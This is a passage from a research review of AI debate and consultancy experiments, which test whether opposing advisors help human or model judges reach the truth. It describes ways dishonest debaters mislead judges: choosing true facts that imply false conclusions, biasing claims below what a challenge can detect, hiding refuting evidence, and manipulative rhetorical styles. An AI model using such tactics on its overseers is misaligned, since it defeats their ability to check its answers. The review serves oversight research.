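| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

With no questions, the larger judge was wrong in six of 318 debates. With one question, it was wrong in 28, an increase too large to attribute to chance. The smaller judge's increase from 18.6% to 21.4% could be due to chance, though its increase with two questions is harder to explain that way. The result for 20 questions comes from only 39 debates. A judge with a 1.9% error rate would have about a 50% chance of making no mistakes in 39 debates, so this result doesn't show that 20 questions are better than none.

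The experimenter read the debates that a judge had got right without questions and wrong with them. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, it had asked about something the honest debater said that was true or nearly true, and the oracle had answered "no". One judge asked whether a state had paid a penalty in iron "without dispute", and the oracle's "no" made the honest debater appear to be lying. The text recorded the payment but didn't mention whether anyone had disputed it, so the oracle should have answered "not addressed".

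In about 80% of the smaller judge's cases, the judge asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater. The oracle confirmed it, and the judge wrongly took this as a sign that the dishonest debater had the better argument. In the blockade debate, for example, a judge could ask whether the Compact had lost its supply of tin and treat a "yes" as support for "weakened". But the loss of tin fits both answers, because it also drove the Compact to smelt iron.

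The experimenter thought the first problem was mostly a flaw in the experiment's design that a better oracle might fix, and noted that the second was already fairly rare in the larger judge. It is therefore unclear whether the results reveal a real weakness in debate. But the experimenter pointed out that people also misread fact-checks and trust speakers for making true but irrelevant statements. The models were weak by late-2026 standards, and the dishonest debaters had no special strategy for exploiting the oracle. It is also unclear whether the smaller judge did badly because the debaters were more capable or because it judged all arguments poorly.

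In the theoretical protocols, the opponent chooses which claim the judge checks, and the rules specify in advance who wins if that claim is false. Here the judge chose the claim and then had to work out what the answer meant for the whole question. An obvious remedy is to have each debater name an opposing claim that would decide the debate if it were false. This would make irrelevant checks less likely, but a wrong answer from the oracle would do even more damage.

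### Accepting a claim only after enough checks

The quotation and oracle experiments left it to the judge to decide how much evidence was enough. Zhang and colleagues propose fixing this in advance, for a person questioning a single AI advisor. In their example, an AI model writes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. Before any discussion, the organiser lists every requirement, such as that a certain speaker's two sessions don't overlap. The review then proceeds as follows:

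1. The organiser picks a requirement at random and asks the model for the relevant entries.
2. The organiser compares these with the original records, and rejects the schedule if they don't match or the requirement isn't met.
3. If the check passes, a running score goes up by an amount that depends on how easily a faulty schedule could have passed.
4. The organiser accepts the schedule once the score reaches a threshold, and rejects it if time runs out first.

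Suppose a speaker called Lee has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. If the organiser picks the requirement about Lee's sessions and reads the times correctly, the check will fail regardless of the model's output. The organiser can also ask for explanations, but these don't raise the score.

If there are J requirements and the schedule has a conflict, a random check has at least a 1/J chance of picking a requirement that fails. People make mistakes, so let c be the lowest probability that the organiser carries out a check correctly. A faulty schedule then passes each check with a probability of at most

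q = 1 − c/J.

The score starts at 1, and each pass multiplies it by 1/q. If the organiser accepts only when the score reaches 1/δ, the probability of ever accepting a faulty schedule is at most δ, no matter how the model adapts its answers during the conversation.

This can take many checks. With 100 requirements, a c of 90% and a δ of 5%, the organiser needs 332 random checks to pass. Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and, under the same assumption about mistakes, would miss a faulty schedule at most 1% of the time. Random checking therefore saves effort only when each check has a good chance of exposing a false claim. Stable arguments in the protocol of Li and colleagues meet this condition because a false conclusion requires many false subclaims.

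Zhang and colleagues give a more favourable example, in which an advisor claims that multiplying two tables of numbers (matrices), A and B, gives a third table, C. The reviewer can check this without working out AB, by multiplying B by a random column of zeros and ones, multiplying A by the result, and comparing the answer with C times the same column. If C is wrong, the two differ at least half the time. Under assumed figures for how tiring and error-prone each task is, a reviewer who made five such checks would accept a wrong C at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91% of the time. A reviewer who spent the same total effort multiplying A and B once by hand would accept a wrong C up to 6.2% of the time, because mistakes are more likely in a long calculation.

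More checks make it harder for a false claim to get through, but each one also gives the reviewer another chance to reject a true claim. The guarantee about false claims needs a value of c that holds even if the advisor presents accurate records in a confusing way. It also depends on the records being correct and the list of requirements capturing what the organiser wanted.

Zhang and colleagues ran simulations with a second AI model as reviewer, but they haven't tested the rule on people. The reviewer chose its own challenges and stopped when it was satisfied, so the guarantee didn't apply. On 198 graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5, as reviewer, accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's right initial answers and 15% of its wrong ones, a J of 0.52. On 513 questions from a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the right ones and 32% of the wrong ones, a J of −0.07.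 They suggest that the reviewer may have lacked the knowledge to check the harder claims and challenged only what it partly understood. A more capable pair, GPT-5.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as reviewer, had a J of 0.37 on the same questions.

### True claims that convey something else

Rules that exclude false claims still let an advisor choose which true ones to present. In the physics debates of Barnes and Christiano, true claims could suggest a false conclusion. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes a similar problem in AI models that read a series of posts. An opponent has good reason to object if the false conclusion would decide the debate, but much less reason if it concerns something else.

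*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* gives the example of a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, but the debater who says so also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The debater can win by choosing evidence that proves the danger and also points to poor maintenance. The judge then reaches the right verdict but also forms a view on what caused the damage, which nobody debated.

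Rayne Holland, Liming Zhu and Jason Xue show how this works with a search problem that has many right answers. To apply this to the bridge, suppose it has 40 defects, and the judge knows that either 30 come from poor maintenance and 10 from bad design, or the reverse. The debater has to name one defect, not say what caused most of them. If it answers honestly by picking a defect at random, and that defect comes from poor maintenance, a judge who thought the two possibilities equally likely should now be 75% sure that poor maintenance caused most of the defects.

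The debater can also exploit this. Suppose only 10 of the defects come from poor maintenance, and the debater deliberately names three of those. A judge who assumes the debater chose them at random will be about 97% sure that most of the defects come from poor maintenance, which is false. All three defects are real, so every check of the debater's claims will pass. The opponent may know the selection is biased, but has nothing to gain by saying so, because the bridge is unsafe either way.

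Holland and colleagues propose a partial remedy for the case described earlier, in which Alice shifts her stated probabilities by amounts too small to lose a challenge. They also let Bob challenge her average error over a series of recent rounds. Averaging tends to cancel random errors but not a consistent bias, so 100 rounds can expose a bias about a tenth the size of the smallest one detectable in a single round. In their theorem, an honest Alice still wins at least 60% of the time, while one whose bias is large enough to detect wins less than 1% of the time. The judge has to check more rounds, and the remedy doesn't stop a debater from choosing among true answers, as in the bridge example.

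### What strict rules exclude

A rule strict enough to keep out most false claims will usually keep out some true ones, possibly including the honest side's best argument. Suppose the right answer to a question about a story depends on the story never mentioning a second letter. No quotation can prove this, so a rule that allowed only verified quotations would exclude the point. If the honest debater may assert it without a quotation, the opponent could refute it, if it were false, by quoting a single mention of a second letter. The judge can treat the opponent's failure to do so as evidence that the claim is true. In consultancy, nobody has a reason to look for a quotation that would disprove the claim, so the same assertion deserves much less trust.

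Limits on length involve a similar trade-off. In preliminary training runs by Kenton and colleagues, critics with no word limit wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but also kept critics from explaining some objections clearly, even when more detail might have helped the judge. With a tight limit, the judge also learns less from what a critic doesn't mention, since the critic may have left it out for lack of space.

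The harm from excluding a good argument depends on the debate format. A judge deciding whether to accept a single answer will probably reject a right answer whose best support is inadmissible, but in training that is usually less harmful than accepting a wrong one. If the debaters defend two opposing answers, the judge has to pick one, so excluding the honest side's best argument helps the wrong answer win. In that format there is a stronger case for labelling claims as checked or unchecked, as the quotation experiments do, and letting debaters make both. The judge then has to decide how far to believe the unchecked claims, and may end up relying on whichever debater seems more credible.

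## Experiments in which the judge cannot see the evidence

Debate has succeeded most clearly in experiments where the debaters read a story and the judge does not. The judge sees only what the debaters write and quote, and software marks which quotations are genuine. Julian Michael, who worked on several of these experiments, says in a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that their purpose is to see whether debate can make a judge who hasn't read the story as accurate as people who have.

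The stories come from QuALITY, a reading test for long texts. Michael and colleagues took questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but that everyone got right with unlimited time. They also dropped questions that needed only a sentence or two of context, so that a single quotation would rarely be enough to answer a question. For each question, they used the most tempting of QuALITY's three wrong answers.

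This design tests missing information rather than missing ability, because the judge could answer most of the questions if it had the story. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Akbir Khan, John Hughes and colleagues, a model judge answered 92.5% of the questions correctly with the story and 48% with only the question and the two answers. Greater ability may not make up for a missing text. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), AI judges looked for errors in answers based on a source document, and a top model without the source did worse than a mid-range model that had it. The errors contradicted the source but fitted the rest of the answer, so checking the answer for consistency could not expose them.

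### Short debates that did not help

Two experiments in 2022 let judges see the story but gave them little time to read it. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue about stories of around 5,000 words. For each question, a writer defended one answer, right or wrong, in up to 500 characters and attached up to three short extracts. Writers earned 10 cents for each judge who chose the answer they defended if it was right, and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

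The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds per question with the whole story on screen. On the questions with the most tempting wrong answers, they were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone and 73.3% of the time when they also had both sides' extracts, presumably because the extracts showed them where to look. Adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further, and judges who had them were right 71.7% of the time.

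Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments had failed because the writers worked independently, without answering each other. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added rebuttals. Ten writers attacked the existing arguments, using extracts of their own, and 16 judges had up to five minutes for each verdict. The judges were right on 74.8% of questions when they had only the story and the extracts, and on 72.2% when they also had the arguments and rebuttals. The difference could easily be due to chance.

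One question asked about the main concern of an alien ship that was carrying people away. The right answer was to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer differed only in calling the masters bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the ship's remark that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged. One took this as a statement of the ship's purpose, while the other argued that wanting captives intact is typical of bounty hunters. The quotation was genuine, but a judge couldn't tell from it which reading was right. A judge with the story could at least have searched it and found no mention of bounty hunters.

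Because these judges could look things up themselves, the two experiments are weak evidence about a judge who can't see the story at all.

### People as debaters

Michael and colleagues hid the whole story from judges in sessions run between February and August 2023. Their 19 participants served as both debaters and judges. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The researchers estimate that a judge with the full story would have scored only about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong official answer.

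The ten-point gap is only just statistically significant. If the two protocols were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 25. The consultancies also started months later than the debates, and six participants belonged to the research team. Still, debates did better on other measures. They averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for consultancies. The scoring rule described earlier penalizes long sessions and confident mistakes, and judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. A judge who stops at once and gives each answer a 50% chance scores −1, so the average judge would have scored higher by not listening to the consultant at all.

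Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants. Human judges were right in 78% of GPT-4's debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 debated poorly. It quoted about a third as much new text per round as people did, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates had already been quoted. It was also worse at deceiving judges. When a consultant defended the wrong answer, GPT-4 misled the judge 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human consultants.

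### Models as debaters

Khan and colleagues got better arguments from a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo. It wrote 16 drafts of each speech, and a model that hadn't seen the story picked the most persuasive. Debates and consultancies both lasted three rounds, and the advisors could write at most 900 words in total. For the main test, the researchers trained and selected 21 people, who gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. AI models also judged debates and consultancies.

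The table gives judges' accuracy in the 2023 and 2024 experiments.

| Advisors | Judges | Without advisors | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2023) | People | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | People | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

With debate, people came close to the 89% that readers with unlimited access to the text score on QuALITY's hard questions, although the two groups answered different sets of questions. People were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters or only read a finished transcript.

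The AI judge's 22-point improvement from consultancy to debate is less impressive than it looks. According to Michael's talk, this judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If so, its 54% accuracy in consultancy means it accepted the consultant's answer roughly 94% of the time when it was right and 86% of the time when it was wrong. Almost any protocol that presented the other side would have improved the judge's accuracy.

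Khan and colleagues also varied the advisors' persuasiveness, measured by how often judges sided with them. Judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, because defending the right answer became a bigger advantage, but less accurate when consultants were more persuasive. The result for debaters matters for training because developers can reward persuasiveness without knowing the right answers. But the study picked the best of 16 drafts, which puts much less pressure on a model than training it to win, and the models' earlier training had already inclined them towards honesty. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

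### What the opponent supplies

Both teams read the sessions in which human judges chose the wrong answer, and recorded the causes of each error. The table shows the percentage of wrong verdicts that each cause contributed to. A verdict could have several causes.

| Cause | Consultancy, 2023 | Debate, 2023 | Consultancy, 2024 | Debate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | 52% | – | 74% | – |
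| Honest side chose or used evidence badly | 20% | 46% | 13% | 67% |
| Judge misread or overlooked something clear | 20% | 38% | 11% | 25% |
| False intuition misled the judge | 24% | 29% | 3% | 5% |
| Honest side didn't answer its opponent properly | 0% | 21% | – | 26% |
| Right answer was only implicit in the story | 8% | 4% | 4% | 14% |

The 2023 percentages come from only about 25 wrong verdicts in each protocol, while the 2024 ones come from 161 in total. In both years, the most common problem in consultancy was that the consultant quoted passages that seemed to support the wrong answer and left out the one that would have refuted it. Judges often asked for contrary evidence, but when they got none, they couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding it or none existed.

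An opponent removes this problem by quoting the missing passage. The judge then depends on the honest debater to find the passage and use it, which explains why poor use of evidence was the most common cause of wrong verdicts in debate. Often the honest debater didn't quote a line in the story that would have proved the right answer or disproved the opponent's claim. Michael et al. and Khan et al. both expect better debaters to make this mistake less often, but they expect better consultants to hide evidence more effectively.

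Judges had seen an average of 3.5% of the story by the end of a debate and 5.8% by the end of a consultancy, so debate's advantage didn't come from showing them more of it. Human consultants quoted 402 characters per round, compared with 362 for human debaters. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants had to quote heavily because judges had no other reason to believe them, whereas a debater's claim gained credibility if the opponent didn't refute it.

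Exposing one false claim also affected how judges treated the debater's other claims. Michael and colleagues didn't tell judges to punish lies, but judges usually ruled against a debater whose opponent had caught them in an obvious lie. This could also hurt the honest side. In 8% of the wrong debate verdicts, the opponent had exposed a false statement by the honest debater.

The opponent's own case seems to matter more than its replies. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* describes a later experiment with trained debaters and a judge that, according to Michael's talk, had learned to give calibrated verdicts. Double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but no replies, separates the effect of the opponent's case from the effect of its replies.

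| Questions | Single consultancy | Double consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Harder | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

Nearly all of the improvement on the easier questions came from reading both cases, while replies accounted for 3.7 of the 9 points on the harder ones. Judges were about as accurate after one round of debate as after two.

Within each case, quotations probably contributed most to the judges' accuracy. Khan and colleagues tested advisors that could only quote, advisors that could only argue, and advisors that could do both, with an AI judge. Judges were most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Letting advisors argue at all helped the side with the wrong answer. In a survey of 16 human judges, 13 said they based their decisions mostly on quotations. More persuasive debaters tended to use genuine quotations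 more often, which may partly explain why accuracy rose with persuasiveness.

When the judge can't see the evidence, debate seems to help largely by making claims checkable through quotation. Suppose a debater says the captain in a story knew about a leak before take-off. A judge without the story can't check this. But if the opponent quotes a scene halfway through the voyage in which the captain is astonished to hear of the leak, the judge can settle the point by reading two sentences. The quotations must be genuine. Khan and colleagues point out that a dishonest debater who could invent them might make up a different story, and the judge couldn't tell which was real.

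Even when both debaters quote accurately, the judge can't check some answers against the quotations alone and has to decide what the evidence means. In a 2024 experiment, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations in 26% of the wrong debate verdicts, and some questions required large inferences from the text.

### Debates in which both sides keep to the facts

Liu and colleagues at Brown University studied debates in which the two sides could disagree only about what the facts meant. For each of four detective stories with known culprits, AI models wrote a debate in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused the innocent person whom earlier readers had suspected most. Each side described the case, made its accusation, and then replied to the other. The researchers instructed both sides to use only facts from the story and not to introduce new evidence in their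 replies.

The researchers used four manipulative styles meant to exploit known weaknesses in human judgment, such as a preference for longer or more technical arguments. They applied each style to each side in two versions, so each story had 16 manipulative debates and one plain one, for a total of 68 debates across all stories. They kept the other side's speeches the same and mostly preserved the facts and reasons on the manipulative side. However, the longer speeches included an extra supporting reason, so their effect may not be due to length alone.

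Each of the 369 participants read one debate, but not the story, and decided which side was accusing the real culprit. They earned a 50-cent bonus if they were right. When the first speaker used a manipulative style, 66.9% of participants sided with that speaker. When the second speaker used it, 49.7% sided with the first speaker. The estimated shift towards whichever side used the style is half of that difference, or 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

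This result combines the four styles. Estimates for the individual styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but only about 75 people judged each style, and none of the effects was statistically significant. There was no evidence that some styles worked better than others.

The comparison with the plain debates is less clear. In those, 70.8% of participants sided with the first speaker, more than when the first speaker used a manipulative style. The raw figures therefore give no sign that the style worked better than arguing plainly. But only 72 people judged the plain debates, so that percentage could be fairly inaccurate.

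The researchers' screening of the debates may also have inflated the estimate. They tried each manipulative debate on six AI models and replaced it unless the style moved at least one verdict towards the side using it and none the other way. But training would select arguments in a similar way, because a debater rewarded by an AI judge would learn to use whatever persuaded that judge. In this experiment, arguments selected for their effect on AI models also affected people.

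Every participant read a debate, so the experiment can't show whether the styles would have worked better or worse for a lone consultant.

A more basic problem was that participants did hardly better than guessing. They identified the right side about 52% of the time overall and 51% of the time in the plain debates. Those who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time.

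Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order. But the culprit's accuser spoke first in every version of two stories and second in every version of the other two, so the latter two mysteries may just have been harder. That wouldn't undermine the estimate for the styles, since the researchers applied them to both sides in every story.

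After the manipulative debates, only 30% of participants correctly said which side seemed more biased. They had ruled for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Spotting the manipulation may have helped them resist it, but Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, and people may find more fault with a side they have just rejected.

In one of the stories, a guest called Fiona steals a diamond necklace. Her pointed heels have left marks in the carpet, but another guest, a colonel, wears a baggy suit with large pockets. Of the 50 participants who explained their verdict on this story, 34 relied mainly on physical evidence, and 29 of those 34 were right. Only 4 of the other 16 were right, and many of those who were wrong reasoned that the colonel could have hidden the necklace in his pockets.

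These readers had no special training, and the mysteries were written to mislead, which may explain much of the difference in accuracy between them and Khan and colleagues' judges. But debaters also couldn't respond to an opponent with a newly found passage, the kind of help that had mattered most in the earlier experiments. A genuine quotation about the colonel's suit wouldn't have helped either, because nobody disputed the size of his pockets, and the judge would still have had to decide whether large pockets were evidence of theft.

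## Experiments in which the judge lacks knowledge or skill

When the judge can already see all the material, an opponent can help only by making the judge better at assessing it. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate does this, using nine sets of 128 two-option questions. Three sets came with an article that only the debaters could read. In the other six, which included mathematics, formal logic, graduate-level science and questions about images, the judge saw the same material as the debaters. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the arguments, and the judges ranged from the much weaker Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

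Debate did better than consultancy on all nine sets of questions when the consultant defended the wrong answer half the time. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only on questions about an article hidden from the judge. On the other questions, a judge somewhat weaker than the debaters gained little or nothing from debate.

Debate looked better when an advisor could choose its own side. In consultancy, judges believed the advisor equally often whether it was right or wrong. Adding a second debater to oppose it made judges slightly less accurate when the advisor was right but much more accurate when it was wrong, so their J rose. Changing the number of turns or letting the judge reason before its verdict made little difference. Kenton and colleagues suspected that the judges were part of the problem, because developers mostly train and test models on answering questions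 directly, and judging a debate may be an unfamiliar task.

### A critic for code, puzzles and mathematics

The tree program at the start came from experiments by Elasky and colleagues, who tested whether a critic helps a weak judge decide if a stronger model's answer is right. The stronger model writes an answer. A second copy of the model reads the answer, reasons about it and states whether it agrees. Both copies then comment for two rounds, and the judge accepts or rejects the answer. For comparison, the experiments included consultancy, in which the model defends its own answer for two rounds without a critic. They also included two shorter formats, one in which the judge sees only the answer and one in which it also sees the critic's first assessment.

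The first experiments used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Every cell must be right for an answer to count. In June 2026 Elasky and colleagues added more than 700 competition mathematics problems. The judges were often far worse at these tasks than the models they judged. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

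The table gives approximate values of J for the critic and the judge in three formats, calculated from the error rates that Elasky and colleagues report.

| Task | Author and critic | Judge | Judge, answer only | Judge, consultancy | Critic | Judge, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
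| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

In the first three pairings, the critic was much better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and debate brought the judge up to roughly the critic's level. In the last two, the critic was no better than a judge who had read only the answer, and debate made no difference. On mathematics, J was higher with debate than with consultancy by 0.13 when Qwen3.5-35B was the judge, 0.12 with gpt-oss-20B and 0.05 with Qwen3-4B, though the last difference could be chance. Overall, debate beat consultancy in five of eight pairings.

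Most of the improvement on code and puzzles came from rejecting more wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash accepted about 49% of wrong puzzle answers after consultancy and 22% after debate, and it accepted nearly all the right answers in both cases. It could solve only one puzzle in eight, so it was evidently much better at checking a specific objection than at finding the answer.

In one puzzle, Claude Opus 4.6 claimed that the output consisted of four quarters, two of them exact copies of the input and two mirror images. Its grid had 165 wrong cells. In consultancy, the judge accepted the answer after checking the rows that the consultant had already checked. In debate, the critic objected that the input shouldn't appear twice, then dropped the point. The judge still checked it against all five worked examples, found that the input appeared only once in each output, and rejected the answer.

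### What the critic has to add

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps under two conditions. The critic must classify answers better than the judge does from the answer alone, and the judge must treat the critic's statements as claims to check. Models found it easier to verify an answer than to produce one in every pairing, including the two in which debate failed, so this difference doesn't predict the results.

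As a test of the second condition, Claude Opus read transcripts and recorded whether the judge had done any checking of its own. The three judges that benefited had checked in at least 88% of their correct verdicts, in both consultancy and debate. For gpt-oss-20B, the share was 82% in consultancy but only 31% in debate, and for Qwen3-4B it fell from 67% to 53%. With a critic present, these two judges tended to summarise what each side had said. gpt-oss-20B was also the judge that invented a special case for n = 0.

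Elasky and colleagues describe this as a capability floor, below which a judge summarises arguments and makes basic arithmetic mistakes when it does try to check them. The floor seems to depend on the subject, since gpt-oss-20B gained from debate on mathematics but not on code. It is also hard to say which condition matters more, because on code both failed in the same two pairings.

To isolate the first condition, Elasky and colleagues kept the same Qwen code debates but replaced the judge with a copy of the critic. Their main score is macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages how well the judge does on right answers and on wrong ones. The new judge scored 0.81 in consultancy, compared with 0.69 for the old one, but both scored about 0.84 in debate. Debate's advantage fell from 0.14 to 0.03 because the stronger judge could find most of the errors without help.

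Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first assessment. For the three successful pairings in the table, judges who saw only that assessment agreed 94% to 99% of the time with judges who read the whole debate. Adding another advocate didn't provide the same benefit as adding a critic. When Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant that wrote and defended its own solution on code, Qwen3.5-35B didn't clearly improve, and Qwen3-4B did worse.

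### Checking the critic or deferring to it

In the code debates, the judge was told not to simply trust either side. It was warned that an author defending its own program might be biased, and was told to do its own trace of the program on any disputed input. To reject a program, the judge needed a specific input and a trace showing that the program gave the wrong output for it. To accept one, it had to confirm that the program worked on at least one non-trivial example.

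These instructions sometimes led the judge to invent errors. In one debate, the author and the critic agreed, correctly, that a program worked. The judge decided that the program would overwrite the last item in a list whenever a certain value was −1, although the line above prevented that. It then traced the same example in two contradictory ways, both wrong. When Elasky and colleagues removed the most sceptical instructions, this judge's macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.77 in consultancy but barely changed in debate, which halved debate's advantage. They regard the smaller advantage, 0.07, as the more reliable estimate, so the first row of the table probably overstates what the critic contributed. Removing these instructions made gpt-oss-20B worse in every format, partly because it then often failed to give its verdict in the required form.

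Judges still depended on the critic after being told to check it. In the June update, Elasky and colleagues report that the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it classified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is expected, because a critic makes more mistakes on hard problems, which are also harder for the judge. But they think the judge is likely "just rubber stamping" much of the time.

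Deference to the critic is hard to reconcile with transcripts in which the same judge almost always did its own checking. Both could be true, because the high rate of checking applies only to correct verdicts, and a judge can trace a program and still let the critic's conclusion determine what it finds. The table doesn't settle the matter either, because a judge who always sided with the critic would have exactly the critic's J, and the judges who benefited came close to it. To distinguish checking from deference, researchers would need to give the same judges confident critics who were wrong on easy problems.

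Critics sometimes make false objections. One simulated a correct program by hand, left out the step that lowers a counter, and concluded that the program printed −1 instead of 3. When the author pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the faulty trace. Critics wrongly objected in 3% to 11% of the code debates but in less than 2% of the puzzle debates. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a faulty trace looks plausible to a judge who can't run the program, while the worked examples quickly expose a false objection about a puzzle.

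### An assisted grader or a debate

Julian Michael, whose work on hidden stories is discussed above, objected online that this "doesn't sound like adversarial debate" and was closer to a grader with extra help. He argued that oversight of a capable system needs to work when the advisors are trying to beat each other, so researchers should test that case.

Elasky and colleagues accepted the description. They had let the critic choose its side partly because consultancy looks worse than it is when consultants must defend answers they think are wrong. They also described rewards that might keep such a critic honest in training. If the two advisors disagree, one gains and the other loses. If they agree, both lose when their answer is wrong and get nothing when it is right. They hope to train models under both these rewards and the usual win-or-lose ones.

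Michael's objection limits what the results can show about dishonest advisors. The authors in these experiments were trying to solve the problem and the critics were trying to assess the answer, so the wrong answers were honest mistakes. An author that knew its program was wrong might hide the flaw where the critic wouldn't look, and a critic rewarded only for winning might object to everything. The results still bear on debate as a whole, because if a well-meaning critic that sees no more than the judge doesn't help, a hostile one is unlikely to do better.

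He also questioned the scoring, because macro-F1 gives higher scores to judges who accept and reject about equally often, even if they are guessing. If half the answers are right, a judge who accepts at random half the time scores 0.50, and one who accepts at random 90% of the time scores about 0.40. Consultancy makes judges accept more, so debate might have scored higher for that reason alone. Elasky and colleagues replied that random judges that accepted as often as the real Qwen3.5-35B judge scored almost the same in both formats, 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy, while the real judge's scores differed by 0.14. They also recalculated the results with J, which is zero for any judge who guesses, and the five improvements remained.

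### People and models judging the same debates

Carro and colleagues went back to assigning debaters their sides, and showed the same debates to human and model judges. They wrote ten pairs of statements on each of ten subjects, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements, one each, in three turns of up to 100 words. The experiments produced 507 verdicts from people and more than 75,000 from models.

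Each participant first said which statement seemed true, then read a debate or took part in a consultancy, and then chose again. Among the 92 people in the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. Among the 80 people in consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Sixteen switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one. But the consultancy group's average confidence rose from 57% to 73%, a larger increase than in debate.

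The improvement after debate is too large to attribute to chance, but the comparison with consultancy is weaker. The debate group happened to start ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The groups' final scores differ by about nine points, and with groups this small, a difference that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The imbalance in how people switched is better evidence for debate than the final scores.

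*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier study of claims about COVID-19, had similar results. Debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%.

Carro and colleagues also asked participants beforehand about the broader subject, for example whether anyone has ever built an aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. Among people who were right about the subject, accuracy on the specific statement rose from 62% to 70%. Among people who were wrong about it, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, a larger improvement but still worse than guessing.

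The rules of the debates may have helped the judges. Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep to a consistent view of the whole subject. In a debate about American policy in the 1970s, the debater defending the false statement therefore had to maintain that nobody had managed reliable supersonic flight. Its opponent replied that Concorde had begun carrying passengers in 1976. A judge who had heard of Concorde could identify the false statement without knowing anything about American policy. A dishonest debater who could admit that Concorde existed and lie only about the policy would have been harder to catch.

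In a further experiment, 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same subject. After the debate on American policy, for instance, they might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the specific question they had answered before the debate. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that what people learn from a debate carries over to related questions, because the score is close to the 57.6% achieved by people who were asked about the debated statement itself. The evidence is weak, because the score isn't reliably better than guessing and the true difference between the two groups could be more than ten points in either direction.

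Model judges gave no such consistent picture. The table shows their accuracy, with the human participants for comparison.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

In the table, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's fall of six points is just short of significance. It also lost about eight points after consultancy, so it seems to have done worse after listening to advisors of either kind than when answering alone.

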